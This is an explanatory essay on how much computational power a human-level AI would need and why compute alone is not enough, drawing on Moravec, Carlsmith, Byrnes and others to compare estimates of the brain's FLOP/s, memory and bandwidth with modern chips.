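# Computational power and general intelligence: why compute is needed, why it is not enough, and how it limits an early AI system

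## What computational power is, and what it means to call it necessary or sufficient

Computational power, or compute, is a machine's capacity to carry out operations, together with the memory and data movement that keep its processors busy. General intelligence is the ability to do the wide range of mental work that people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess. People have long disagreed about how much general intelligence depends on compute. Some researchers expected thinking machines to arrive roughly when computers became as powerful as brains. Critics answered that a powerful computer does nothing intelligent without the right program. The usual view is that compute is necessary but not sufficient, but this means little until someone specifies how much compute, for what level of performance, and with which program.

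### Arithmetic, memory and data movement

The common unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, which the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

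In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) measured computational power in FLOP/s but warned that this measure leaves a good deal out. If a machine cannot store the information a task needs, or cannot get it to the processor in time, the arithmetic units sit idle. One of his examples is a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Storing the strengths of the simulated connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes, far more memory than Izhikevich had, so his program used extra arithmetic to rebuild the brain's anatomy at every time step.

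Nvidia's B200, for example, is a processor for AI data centres announced in 2024. It has 192 gigabytes of memory and can read from it at 8 terabytes per second, a rate called its memory bandwidth. Its advertised peak speed for running AI models is 20 petaFLOP/s, or 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. In remarks reported by the National Academies, Nvidia's Bill Dally attributed much of the past decade's gain in AI chips to engineers reducing the number of bits per number from 32 to 4. An operation on 4-bit numbers uses fewer resources and is less precise than one on 32-bit numbers, so the advertised speeds of two chips may be for operations of different precision. These are also peak speeds, as *Transformative AI and Compute* points out, and real programs usually fall short of them.

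Running a language model shows why bandwidth matters. The model consists mainly of parameters (also called weights), the adjustable numbers that training sets. It reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 100 billion parameters at 4 bits each occupies 50 gigabytes and fits in the B200's memory. One token therefore takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, which the chip at its peak could finish in a hundred-thousandth of a second. But the chip must also read all 50 gigabytes of weights, which takes about six thousandths of a second. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators avoid much of this idle time by serving many users at once, because reading the weights once can then produce a token for each of them.

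Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, and inference compute is the number needed to run the finished model. Training compute can be far larger. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. Training takes so much compute because it consists of running the model again and again. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about five million games against itself. A computer that could run a human-level system might therefore be far too small to have trained it.

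### The hardware forecasts and the software objection

The modern form of the dispute comes from forecasts that used the growth of hardware to predict when machines would become intelligent. The best known is by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that a $10 million supercomputer would have computing power on the scale of the brain before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) gives the reasoning behind such figures. Computer vision programs that did the work of the retina's edge and motion detectors needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), and the whole brain is 100,000 times larger than the retina, so Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

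Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, linked hardware to intelligence by arguing that AI programs had improved at the same pace as researchers' computers. In robot vision, his own field, he matched abilities to computer speeds: 100 MIPS was enough to follow a road, 1,000 MIPS would give a coarse sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 MIPS could find objects in clutter. Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), made a similar forecast from his own estimates of the brain's capacity.

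The long-standing objection is that a computer needs software to do what a brain does, and that this software might be very hard to write. Carlsmith lists the computer scientists Jaron Lanier and Stuart Russell among those who have raised it. The economist Robin Hanson put a sharper version to Moravec in an exchange that the journal published with the paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). Hanson argued that if progress in a field depends on accumulating knowledge, there is no particular reason for AI's abilities in that field to track the available processing power.

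Both forecasters had considered the problem. Moravec replied that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the circumstances of the time, and he offered reasons why AI researchers had worked for so long without more of it. Kurzweil devoted a chapter to software and argued that researchers could get it by reverse-engineering the brain, region by region.

Readers have often confused forecasts of computing power with forecasts of machine intelligence. A 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Hans Moravec*, noted that Moravec now expected human-level machines by 2040 and concluded that he had pushed his forecast back by ten to thirty years. But his 1988 forecasts, which the post used for comparison, were for computing power.

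In 2020, Carlsmith cited a chip, Nvidia's V100, that performed about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. If one instruction counts as roughly one FLOP, that speed matches Moravec's estimate for the brain, yet nobody had a program that made a V100 as capable as a person. This is strong evidence against the idea that intelligence arrives once hardware matches the brain. It is much weaker evidence against Moravec's claim that hardware sets the pace of AI progress, since he could answer that researchers are held up by the hardware needed for training rather than for running a program.

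### Level, speed and algorithm

A claim that some amount of compute is enough for general intelligence must first specify a level of performance. Carlsmith looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, where a task is a specified relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include turning a description of a complex software problem into working code within an hour and reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week. He does not require consciousness or a single mind that equals the best human in every field at once. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* requires AI to perform all cognitive tasks as well as human professionals do, but allows many AI systems to share the work.

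The definition can also include cost. *Human-level AI* (2014), from the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes human-level AI at any cost from human-level AI at the cost of a human. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimates that a person earns very roughly $100 an hour, so a computer that runs continuously for three years can compete on price if it costs up to about $2.6 million. A system that needed a billion-dollar supercomputer to do one person's work would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

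These definitions share a common core: the ability to learn and do nearly all the mental work that people do, about as well and as fast as a competent person. A higher standard need not mean more compute. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) estimates what it would take to run a system that invents new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, after a few years of work on its efficiency. Byrnes compared his answer with a forecast on the site Metaculus, where 108 people had given a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human-parity system five years after its first demonstration. He thought this was at least three thousand times too high, even though he described the bar in the Metaculus test as "much much lower" than his own.

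He suggests that the two estimates may describe different programs. A very large language model, built by roughly the methods of 2023, might pass the easier test by brute force but need a huge computer to do it. Meeting the harder standard would require new ideas, and a program built on them might need far less computing power.

A little notation keeps these things apart. Let C(A, L, v) be the FLOP/s that an algorithm A needs to reach performance level L at speed v, and let it be infinite if A never reaches L on any machine. Then, for a given level and speed:

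- An amount F is **necessary** if no possible algorithm can manage with less, that is, if F is no greater than the minimum of C(A, L, v) over all A.
- F is **sufficient in principle** if at least one possible algorithm can manage with F, whether or not anyone knows that algorithm.
- F is **sufficient for A** if F is at least C(A, L, v) for the particular algorithm that someone has.

This discussion assumes that a system has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors working, but not so much memory that it could store every answer in a table. With such a table, it would need hardly any arithmetic.

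Slow hardware can often do the same work as fast hardware, so whether it is sufficient depends on how soon the result is needed. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* reports that programs for finding objects in clutter took about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS, the same work would take a few seconds. The slower machine is sufficient for someone who can wait, but useless for a robot that must pick up a part immediately.

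Claims of necessity are harder to establish than claims of sufficiency. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a builder who wants to know how many bricks a bridge needs and has one old bridge to study. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but the builder still cannot tell whether fewer would do. Similarly, the brain can support a claim that some amount of compute suffices, but on its own it does not show that less would fail. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient on at least some tasks that use most of its resources, a claim Carlsmith did not investigate. If Christiano is right, the brain is better evidence about the minimum than the old bridge is.

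The minimum computation a task needs also depends on whether we consider all possible algorithms or only known ones. The minimum over all possible algorithms is fixed, but the minimum over known algorithms, which is what matters to anyone who wants to build a system, falls whenever someone discovers a more efficient algorithm.

### Trading hardware against software

If better programs need less hardware, then many combinations of the two should give the same result. AI Impacts' *Research topic* proposes to model this with indifference curves from economics, and Carlsmith recommends this picture. The horizontal axis shows the amount of hardware, and the vertical axis shows the quality of software. Each curve joins combinations that perform equally well, and it slopes downward because more of one makes up for less of the other. Curves for higher performance lie further from the origin.

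Chess gives two points on one such curve. In 1997, the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, by the pseudonymous hippke, reports that a modern version of the chess program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on a 486 processor, a personal-computer chip from 1994.

The brain is a reference point for general intelligence. AI Impacts calls hardware human-level when it performs as many computations as a brain at no greater cost, and software human-level when it uses hardware as efficiently as a brain does. Together they would produce human-level AI, but so would worse software on better hardware, or better software on worse hardware. If hardware gets ahead of software, the result is a compute overhang, in which a newly found algorithm could immediately use machines that already exist. In 2019, *On AI and Compute* expected this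 outcome, with researchers "left waiting on algorithmic advances".

That essay also offers a formula, Capability = Compute × Algorithms, which gives the curves an exact shape. If compute is halved, an algorithm twice as good makes up for it. The formula is a reasonable rough guide over a modest range, but taken literally it implies that a good enough algorithm could run on an arbitrarily small computer, which cannot be right. A program that must use a million separate inputs has to perform at least about a million operations, however well it is designed. A realistic curve must therefore become vertical at some amount of compute, and that amount is the necessary minimum.

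AI Impacts lists reasons to distrust this picture altogether. Hardware and software may not be measurable as single levels, performance also depends on the training data, and different problems may behave differently. Chess supports part of this concern. hippke found that chess programs built on neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than classical programs do, so which program is better depends on the machine.

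The axes are not independent either. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* describes how, at 1 MIPS, the best robot vision came from finely hand-crafted programs, while 100 MIPS allowed programs to weigh their inputs against a wide range of hypotheses. Faster hardware changed which software was worth writing. Training takes this further, because an organisation that buys more compute can use it, together with data, to produce software that nobody would have known how to write by hand.

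This picture alone also doesn't show how much an existing system would gain from a larger computer. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) left that question open and noted that the answer depends on how the gain is measured. Suppose each doubling of hardware added twenty IQ points. Measured in IQ, the return would be slow and logarithmic. But if twenty points above the smartest human were enough to solve problems that thousands of scientists had failed to solve, the return measured in discoveries would be explosive.

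### Four claims under one formula

"Necessary but not sufficient" covers several claims that need different evidence. One is that general intelligence at a given level and speed requires some minimum amount of compute. Such a minimum almost certainly exists, but people disagree about its size by many orders of magnitude.

A second claim is that compute is not enough without the right program. This is almost self-evident for a machine with no software. It is less obvious when the machine can be trained, because a simple learning method with enough compute and data might produce the right program. The question is then how much someone must build into the method beforehand.

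A further claim is that scaling up present AI methods, by adding parameters, data and training compute without changing the method, will not be enough. This does not follow from the second claim, because even if intelligence requires the right program, present methods may already be capable of producing that program at a larger size. Only evidence about how those methods behave as they grow can settle the question.

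The last claim is that a shortage of compute would hold back an early system, meaning one of the first with roughly human-level general ability, before years of efficiency work. Whether it would depends on how much compute that system's own algorithm needs. The theoretical minimum could be tiny, but that would not help a system whose algorithm needs far more. Byrnes doubts the common expectation that the first such systems will be so inefficient that they barely run on the world's largest computing clusters. He argues that far more people experiment on small clusters than on huge ones, and that a startup or university group that found a much better algorithm might bring it to human level on the machines it already had.

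## How much computation a human-level mind needs

The human brain is the only working example of a human-level mind. Studying it can show that a certain amount of computation is enough, but not that a smaller amount would be too little. Estimates based on the brain are therefore upper bounds on the computation that the best possible program would need.

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises a longer study for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He considered four ways of estimating the required FLOP/s from facts about the brain. The estimates range from about 10^12 to more than 10^21. Much of this spread comes from disagreement about how much of the brain's detail a computer would have to reproduce.

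### Counting synapses and spikes

The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons. A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a fibre that branches to many other neurons. At each junction, or synapse, the spike usually releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to send its own spike.

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model these cells well enough to match what the brain can do. Simulating the brain in extreme detail would take an enormous amount, but a process inside a cell affects the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others. A model that responds to incoming signals as the cell does can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's biology.

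The main calculation multiplies three quantities:

- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses
- 0.1 to 1 spikes per second arriving at each synapse
- 1 to 100 FLOP for each arriving spike

The low figures give 10^13 FLOP/s and the high figures give 10^17. One FLOP per spike is enough for a simple model in which each spike adds a number to the receiving neuron's running total. The higher figure of 100 FLOP per spike allows for more complicated effects.

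A model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, so 10^11 neurons again need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The top of that range is enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because learning changes the synapses and nobody knows exactly how. Carlsmith thinks it probably fits within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. The brain also signals in other ways, such as through local electric fields and cells other than neurons. He expects these to add little to the total because each is slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant to the brain's performance than ordinary spikes.

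All these choices are open to dispute. For example, Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) used a deep neural network to model the behaviour of a single neuron, and Carlsmith notes that their model could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. But this too would be only an upper bound, since a model that needs less computation might reproduce the neuron's behaviour just as well.

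Other considerations lower the estimate. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a model of every one may be more detailed than necessary. Evolution also had to build the brain from slow parts inside a small skull, and it could never start again with a new design. The same kind of counting can also overestimate what computers do when it is applied to them. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones.

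### Scaling up from vision

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. Moravec applied it to the retina, but his estimate of about 10^9 calculations per second covered only the detection of edges and motion. The retina also anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light and signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Carlsmith estimates that neural networks trained to predict the firing of the retina's roughly one million output cells would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover them all.

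Scaling from the retina to the brain is also uncertain. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, energy use, neurons or synapses. With these factors, Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain, while the neural networks give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats the higher range as only weak evidence that his mechanistic estimate is too low. Nobody has shown that the retina's task requires networks that large, and the retina is more specialised than most of the brain.

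He makes a similar estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. In his middle case, Carlsmith makes two guesses:

- A network that matched people fully would need 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s.
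- Recognition of this kind uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's.

Dividing 10^12 by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up", so the estimate's agreement with his mechanistic range is weak evidence, though it makes it somewhat less likely that the range is far too low.

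### The brain's energy use and communication

A third approach uses physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information: kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is roughly 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

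Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits because the result does not preserve the inputs. If a program adds two numbers and keeps only the answer, 5, nobody can tell whether it added 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. An ideal computer that ran on the brain's power supply and erased one bit per FLOP could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith lowers this figure to about 10^21 for 8-bit numbers and about 10^19 for the multiplier circuits that chips use today.

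These figures limit how many ordinary FLOP/s a 20-watt computer at body temperature could perform, but they don't strictly limit how many FLOP/s it takes to match a brain. The brain might not use anything like floating-point arithmetic, and a computer might need many FLOP to imitate one physical event in a neuron. In theory, a machine can also carry out complicated computations while erasing very few bits.

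Still, most of what is known about neurons suggests that the requirement is far below these limits. Carlsmith reports that a typical spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 times the energy kT. If the brain worked close to the Landauer limit, each spike would have to account for millions of FLOP of unavoidable computation. Byrnes finds this implausible because a neuron spends much of its energy moving a spike along a fibre, which carries a bit from one place to another without computing anything. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were also confident that the requirement is well below the limit, though others were not.

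A computer also doesn't have to run on the brain's 20 watts. Byrnes calculates that a machine using a thousand times the brain's power would cost about $2 an hour in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The brain's efficiency matters more for how far hardware might eventually improve. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, who runs the compute-market startup vast.ai, reasons that if the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than the practical physical limits allow, hardware can improve by roughly another factor of a million after it has matched the brain.

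The last of Carlsmith's methods compares how fast brains and computers move information. Designers usually balance communication against arithmetic, so the capacity for one is a clue to the capacity for the other. Christiano loosely estimated the brain's communication capacity and found it comparable to or lower than that of Nvidia's V100, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less for the brain. AI Impacts got a much higher figure by treating each spike through a synapse as one step along a link in a network, a quantity that supercomputer benchmarks also measure. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every such step per second. At that ratio, the brain would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

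The comparison with supercomputers assumes that the brain balances arithmetic and communication as those machines do. We have little reason to expect this, because a synapse both stores and processes information, while a supercomputer moves data between separate memory and processors. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate and gave both little weight.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. In his full report, he adds that he is not a neuroscientist, that the field has no consensus, and that the experts he consulted may have favoured lower figures than their colleagues would.

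Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip from 2024, has an advertised peak speed of about twenty times 10^15 FLOP/s when working with 4-bit numbers. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, one chip already performs enough arithmetic for a human-level mind. It is less clear whether the chip could store and move the information such a mind uses.

### The case for one gaming card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from the mechanistic method and argues for figures near the bottom of its range. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15 because he thinks the larger number comes partly from assuming that every neuron has as many synapses as the cortex's pyramidal cells, when many have far fewer. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better average than 1. He counts one FLOP for each spike at a synapse, citing a model in which a neuron's branches mostly combine their inputs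 with logical ANDs and ORs. With some room for error in the firing rate, this gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

He would then reduce the figure, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers who understood how the brain learns could write the same learning algorithm directly for a computer chip instead of simulating neurons. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly in a few steps, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer.

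In a December 2025 update, Byrnes added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to make his program run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Less faithful programs had run the same games acceptably on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, at about 1/120 of that PC's clock speed, because they ignored detail that didn't matter.

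But the people who wrote those programs knew what the console was supposed to do and could see immediately whether a game still worked. No one knows the brain's algorithms well enough to say which details can be left out. Byrnes admits he gives no justification for his factor of 100.

His conclusion does not depend on that factor, because he considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound even without the full saving. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card on sale in 2023, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC with this card could run a mind as inventive as von Neumann's at human speed. He assumes about three years of work on efficiency after people learn how to build such a mind. He gives 85% to the weaker claim that a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

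In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) again put the requirement at roughly one gaming card, this time including the compute for training. He based this largely on his views about what computations the brain performs, and he expects the system to use a learning method that nobody has yet discovered. The newer estimate therefore mainly restates his position, with little independent evidence behind it.

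The doubt he ranks highest is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation. They might still reach human level by using far more hardware, and then fail to find the principle in the next few years. In that case, a gaming card could be enough in theory, while every existing program needed a data centre.

### How much a mind has to store

The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. If a mind needed one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, it would occupy 100 terabytes, or about four thousand times the card's memory. Byrnes therefore has to argue that the brain's knowledge takes up much less memory than its number of synapses suggests.

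Byrnes based his estimate on GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. He guessed that engineers could compress it to about 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it would still hold a hundred times as much as any person knows about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and the like. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take about 1 gigabyte. He thought that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores such information, so he multiplied by ten and got 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex.

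Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes, and Byrnes thought even that rate might be too high. The card could read all 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second.

This leaves less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which seems very wasteful. Byrnes suggests that the brain needs many synapses to store one piece of information because synapses also do the computing. If a fact is used in a thousand calculations, it may need a thousand synapses. Similarly, a computer can use one set of edge-detecting parameters for every part of an image, while each small patch of visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately.

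Another commenter found the argument circular because Byrnes had assumed that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language ability requires, when how much capacity that ability requires was the question being argued. Gunnar Zarncke brought up Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At a megabyte each, the books would take up 9 gigabytes. Good compression might reduce this to about 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised telephone directories, which are harder to compress.

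In June 2024, Byrnes called his original figure "pretty shaky" and raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. Holding that much would take five 24-gigabyte cards, or a PC that kept most of the knowledge in slower memory and fetched pieces when the program needed them. Even if all the data fit in one card's memory, reading it at 10^12 bytes per second would take a tenth of a second, so the card could read it all only ten times a second.

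Byrnes nevertheless kept his 75%. The 100 gigabytes is an upper limit, so the true amount could still fit on the card, and he had already allowed for errors of this size. He also argues that a mind uses only a small part of its knowledge at any moment. People often need a hint before they remember something, which would be odd if the brain searched all its memories with every thought. This is a good reason to think that a computer would not need to read all its stored knowledge many times a second, but it does less to solve the problem of where to keep that knowledge.

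Byrnes made another correction that may matter more. He had originally confused the knowledge a mind uses with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them. This would explain why AI developers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Byrnes thinks a mind has to consult this large store less than 1% of the time, even if it keeps learning while it works. If he is wrong, a gaming card would have much too little memory.

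Cannell expects general AI to need models of about the brain's size, with around 100 trillion parameters. Such a model would need far more B200 chips for memory than for computation. At 4 bits per parameter, it would occupy 50 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 260 B200s. Cannell estimates that human thought runs at roughly nine tokens per second. At that speed, with two FLOP per parameter for each token, the model would need only 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of one B200's advertised peak.

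Running many copies of the model together would again make better use of the chips. But Cannell points out that each copy also needs its own working memory for the text it has read and written so far. If a model had 1 terabyte of weights and each copy needed 1 terabyte of working memory, keeping the processors fully busy would take about a thousand copies, and so about 1,000 terabytes of memory.

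### Sparse circuits on dense hardware

A commenter on Byrnes's post accepted his figure of about 10^14 spikes through synapses per second but rejected his conclusion. The commenter argued that each neuron connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, while graphics cards reach their advertised speeds only when they multiply tables of numbers with few zeros. Representing the brain's connections as tables for these cards would take at least ten times as many entries as there are synapses, and most entries would be zero. Updating 10^15 entries a hundred times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s.

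The commenter's other objection was about memory bandwidth. A card running a single mind cannot reuse each parameter across many copies, so it has to read about one byte from memory for every operation. At 10^14 operations per second, it would have to read 10^14 bytes per second, which is the combined bandwidth of a hundred RTX 4090s. The same calculation gives about 13 B200s, which each read 8 terabytes per second.

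In the same discussion, a computer engineer who works on AI chips reached a similar total by assuming that every synapse needs an update a thousand times a second. The estimates differ mainly in how often they count each synapse:

| Estimate | Synapses or table entries | Updates per second | FLOP per update | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10^14 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Carlsmith | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10^13 to 10^17 |
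| Commenter, for dense hardware | 10^15, mostly zeros | 100 | 1 | 10^17 |
| Computer engineer | 6.8 × 10^13 | 1,000 | 1 | 6.8 × 10^16 |

David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, also argued for about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which for 10^14 synapses again comes to 10^17 FLOP per second. In the commenter's and the engineer's calculations, most of the computation is for synapses that no spike has reached. A program could skip those synapses, but it would then have to fetch data for the active ones from scattered places in memory, which brings back the bandwidth problem.

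Byrnes replied that a good program does not need to copy the brain's circuit. For instance, if the brain represents an idea by a small set of active neurons, a computer could give that set a serial number and store the number.

The commenter thought that compressing information this way usually makes it take more computation to use, because the program must consult the whole compact representation to recover any one piece. On this view, the brain has so many synapses because they reduce the computation it needs. Byrnes tested the idea with GPT-3. He estimated that one forward and backward pass of GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP, and compared this to a person having one thought in 0.3 seconds. If a tenth of the cortex does the same sort of work at 10^13 FLOP/s, the thought takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3 uses. So the brain does not seem to do more thinking per operation than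 GPT-3.

With slightly different assumptions, the commenter found that GPT-3 and the brain's language areas use about the same amount of computation, within the uncertainty. Neither calculation is conclusive, because both treat one pass through GPT-3 as equal to a human thought. Anyone who believes that human thoughts contain much more than GPT-3's output will reject that comparison.

Much of this dispute arises because the estimates of C(A, L, v), the speed an algorithm A needs, are for different algorithms. The commenter and the engineer assumed an algorithm that keeps the brain's circuit more or less intact, while Byrnes assumed one that does the same job in a way better suited to the chip. Both sides could be right. The practical difference is also smaller than it first appears. The engineer calculated that a system with enough memory for every synapse would need about 960 Nvidia A100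 chips and cost perhaps $50 million in all. That is far beyond a hobbyist's means, but the engineer thought the AI companies of the time could easily afford it.

### How low the minimum could be

All these figures are upper bounds, and the best possible program could need far less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning about the dangers of AI, has given the lowest estimates. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably run a mind equal to a human's, at human speed, on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers, given a hundred years or perhaps a thousand, could get fairly close to doing it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes could find no written argument for either claim.

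One objection to the idea that a 286 could run a human-level mind is that it would be too slow to process video. A program that watches video has to perform at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. At 640 by 480 pixels and 25 frames per second, three operations per pixel come to 23 million per second, while the early 286 chips ran at roughly 6 to 12 million clock cycles per second. This is a sound argument that a 286 could not see as people do, but a weaker argument that it could not think as people do, because blind people have general intelligence too, and a text-only system would have far less input to process.

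Byrnes's own objection is that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspects that the world is too complicated for anyone to act like a human with so little stored knowledge. At 100 bits per second, the learning rate he used to check his estimate for the brain, about two weeks of learning would fill 16 megabytes. A program can sometimes work out a fact again instead of storing it, but a 286 is probably too slow to make up the difference this way. This objection seems stronger than the one from vision because it applies to any system with broad knowledge, but it still depends on a judgement about how much knowledge people need, and Byrnes calls it a hunch.

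On the other side, the commenter jrincayc argued that it would be very hard to prove that a 1995 home computer could not become the seed of a more powerful AI. Such a computer could store the genome of a simple bacterium, *Pelagibacter ubique*, which has about 1.3 million base pairs, along with a simple model of every atom in the bacterium's largest protein. The commenter suggested that this might be enough for the computer to design and build successively better hardware. The genome would take only about a third of a megabyte. But storing a genome is much easier than designing a new organism or machine, and jrincayc did not estimate how much computation the design would take.

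A proof that general intelligence requires, say, 10^12 FLOP/s is a long way off. Even for precisely defined problems, researchers have rarely proved that every possible program must do much more work than it takes to read the input, and general intelligence is not precisely defined.

Particular tasks give indirect evidence. In 2018, Christiano observed that a program can play chess much better than any human with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes checked this by comparing an AlphaZero-style chess network, which he thought had fewer than 50 million parameters, with a honey bee, which has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses. The number of parameters is an imperfect measure of computation, because such a program runs its network on many positions before each move.

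The classical chess programs that hippke tested reached Deep Blue's strength on a 486 chip, which executes fewer than 10^8 instructions per second. For comparison, Carlsmith's mechanistic method, applied to a billion synapses, gives an estimate of 10^8 to 10^11 FLOP/s for a bee's brain.

Chess turned out to need very little computation, though people once thought of it as a demanding test of human intelligence. Christiano thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but he is unsure how much better. He considers it conceivable that a crow-level intelligence designed for science and engineering would outdo people at both.

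Chess may be a misleading guide, however. Its rules fit on a page, and a program can check the consequences of a move exactly and very quickly. A scientist needs broad knowledge and often has to run a slow experiment to test an idea. The chess result shows that a brain can be extremely inefficient at a task evolution did not prepare it for. Science is also such a task, but we don't know how much of that inefficiency a good design could remove there.

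The minimum also depends on how much memory the system may use. The extreme case is the giant look-up table that the earlier definitions ruled out, which stores a response to every possible sequence of inputs. For inputs of only 100 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, the table would need about 10^143 entries, while the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. Someone would also have to work out all the responses in advance, so most of the computation would happen before the table was used.

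Carlsmith excludes such extreme cases too. He notes that even without them, a program may be able to use fewer FLOP/s by using more of another resource, so there may be no single minimum number of FLOP/s for a human-level mind.

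## Why computation without the right program is not enough

The argument that compute is not sufficient for general intelligence has three steps:

1. A computer does only what its program specifies.
2. Almost no programs are intelligent.
3. Compute therefore yields general intelligence only if someone supplies an intelligent program or a practical way of finding one.

The first premise applies to trained systems as well as hand-written ones, because a training procedure is itself a program. It also explains why a huge amount of computation can produce no intelligence. Until September 2022, the people who maintained the cryptocurrency Ethereum competed to solve numerical puzzles by trial and error. Cannell estimates that from 2018 onwards their machines could otherwise have performed about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about a hundred times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that the research institute Epoch AI estimates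 was used to train Grok 4, xAI's 2025 language model. The Ethereum machines learned nothing, because their program contained no procedure for learning.

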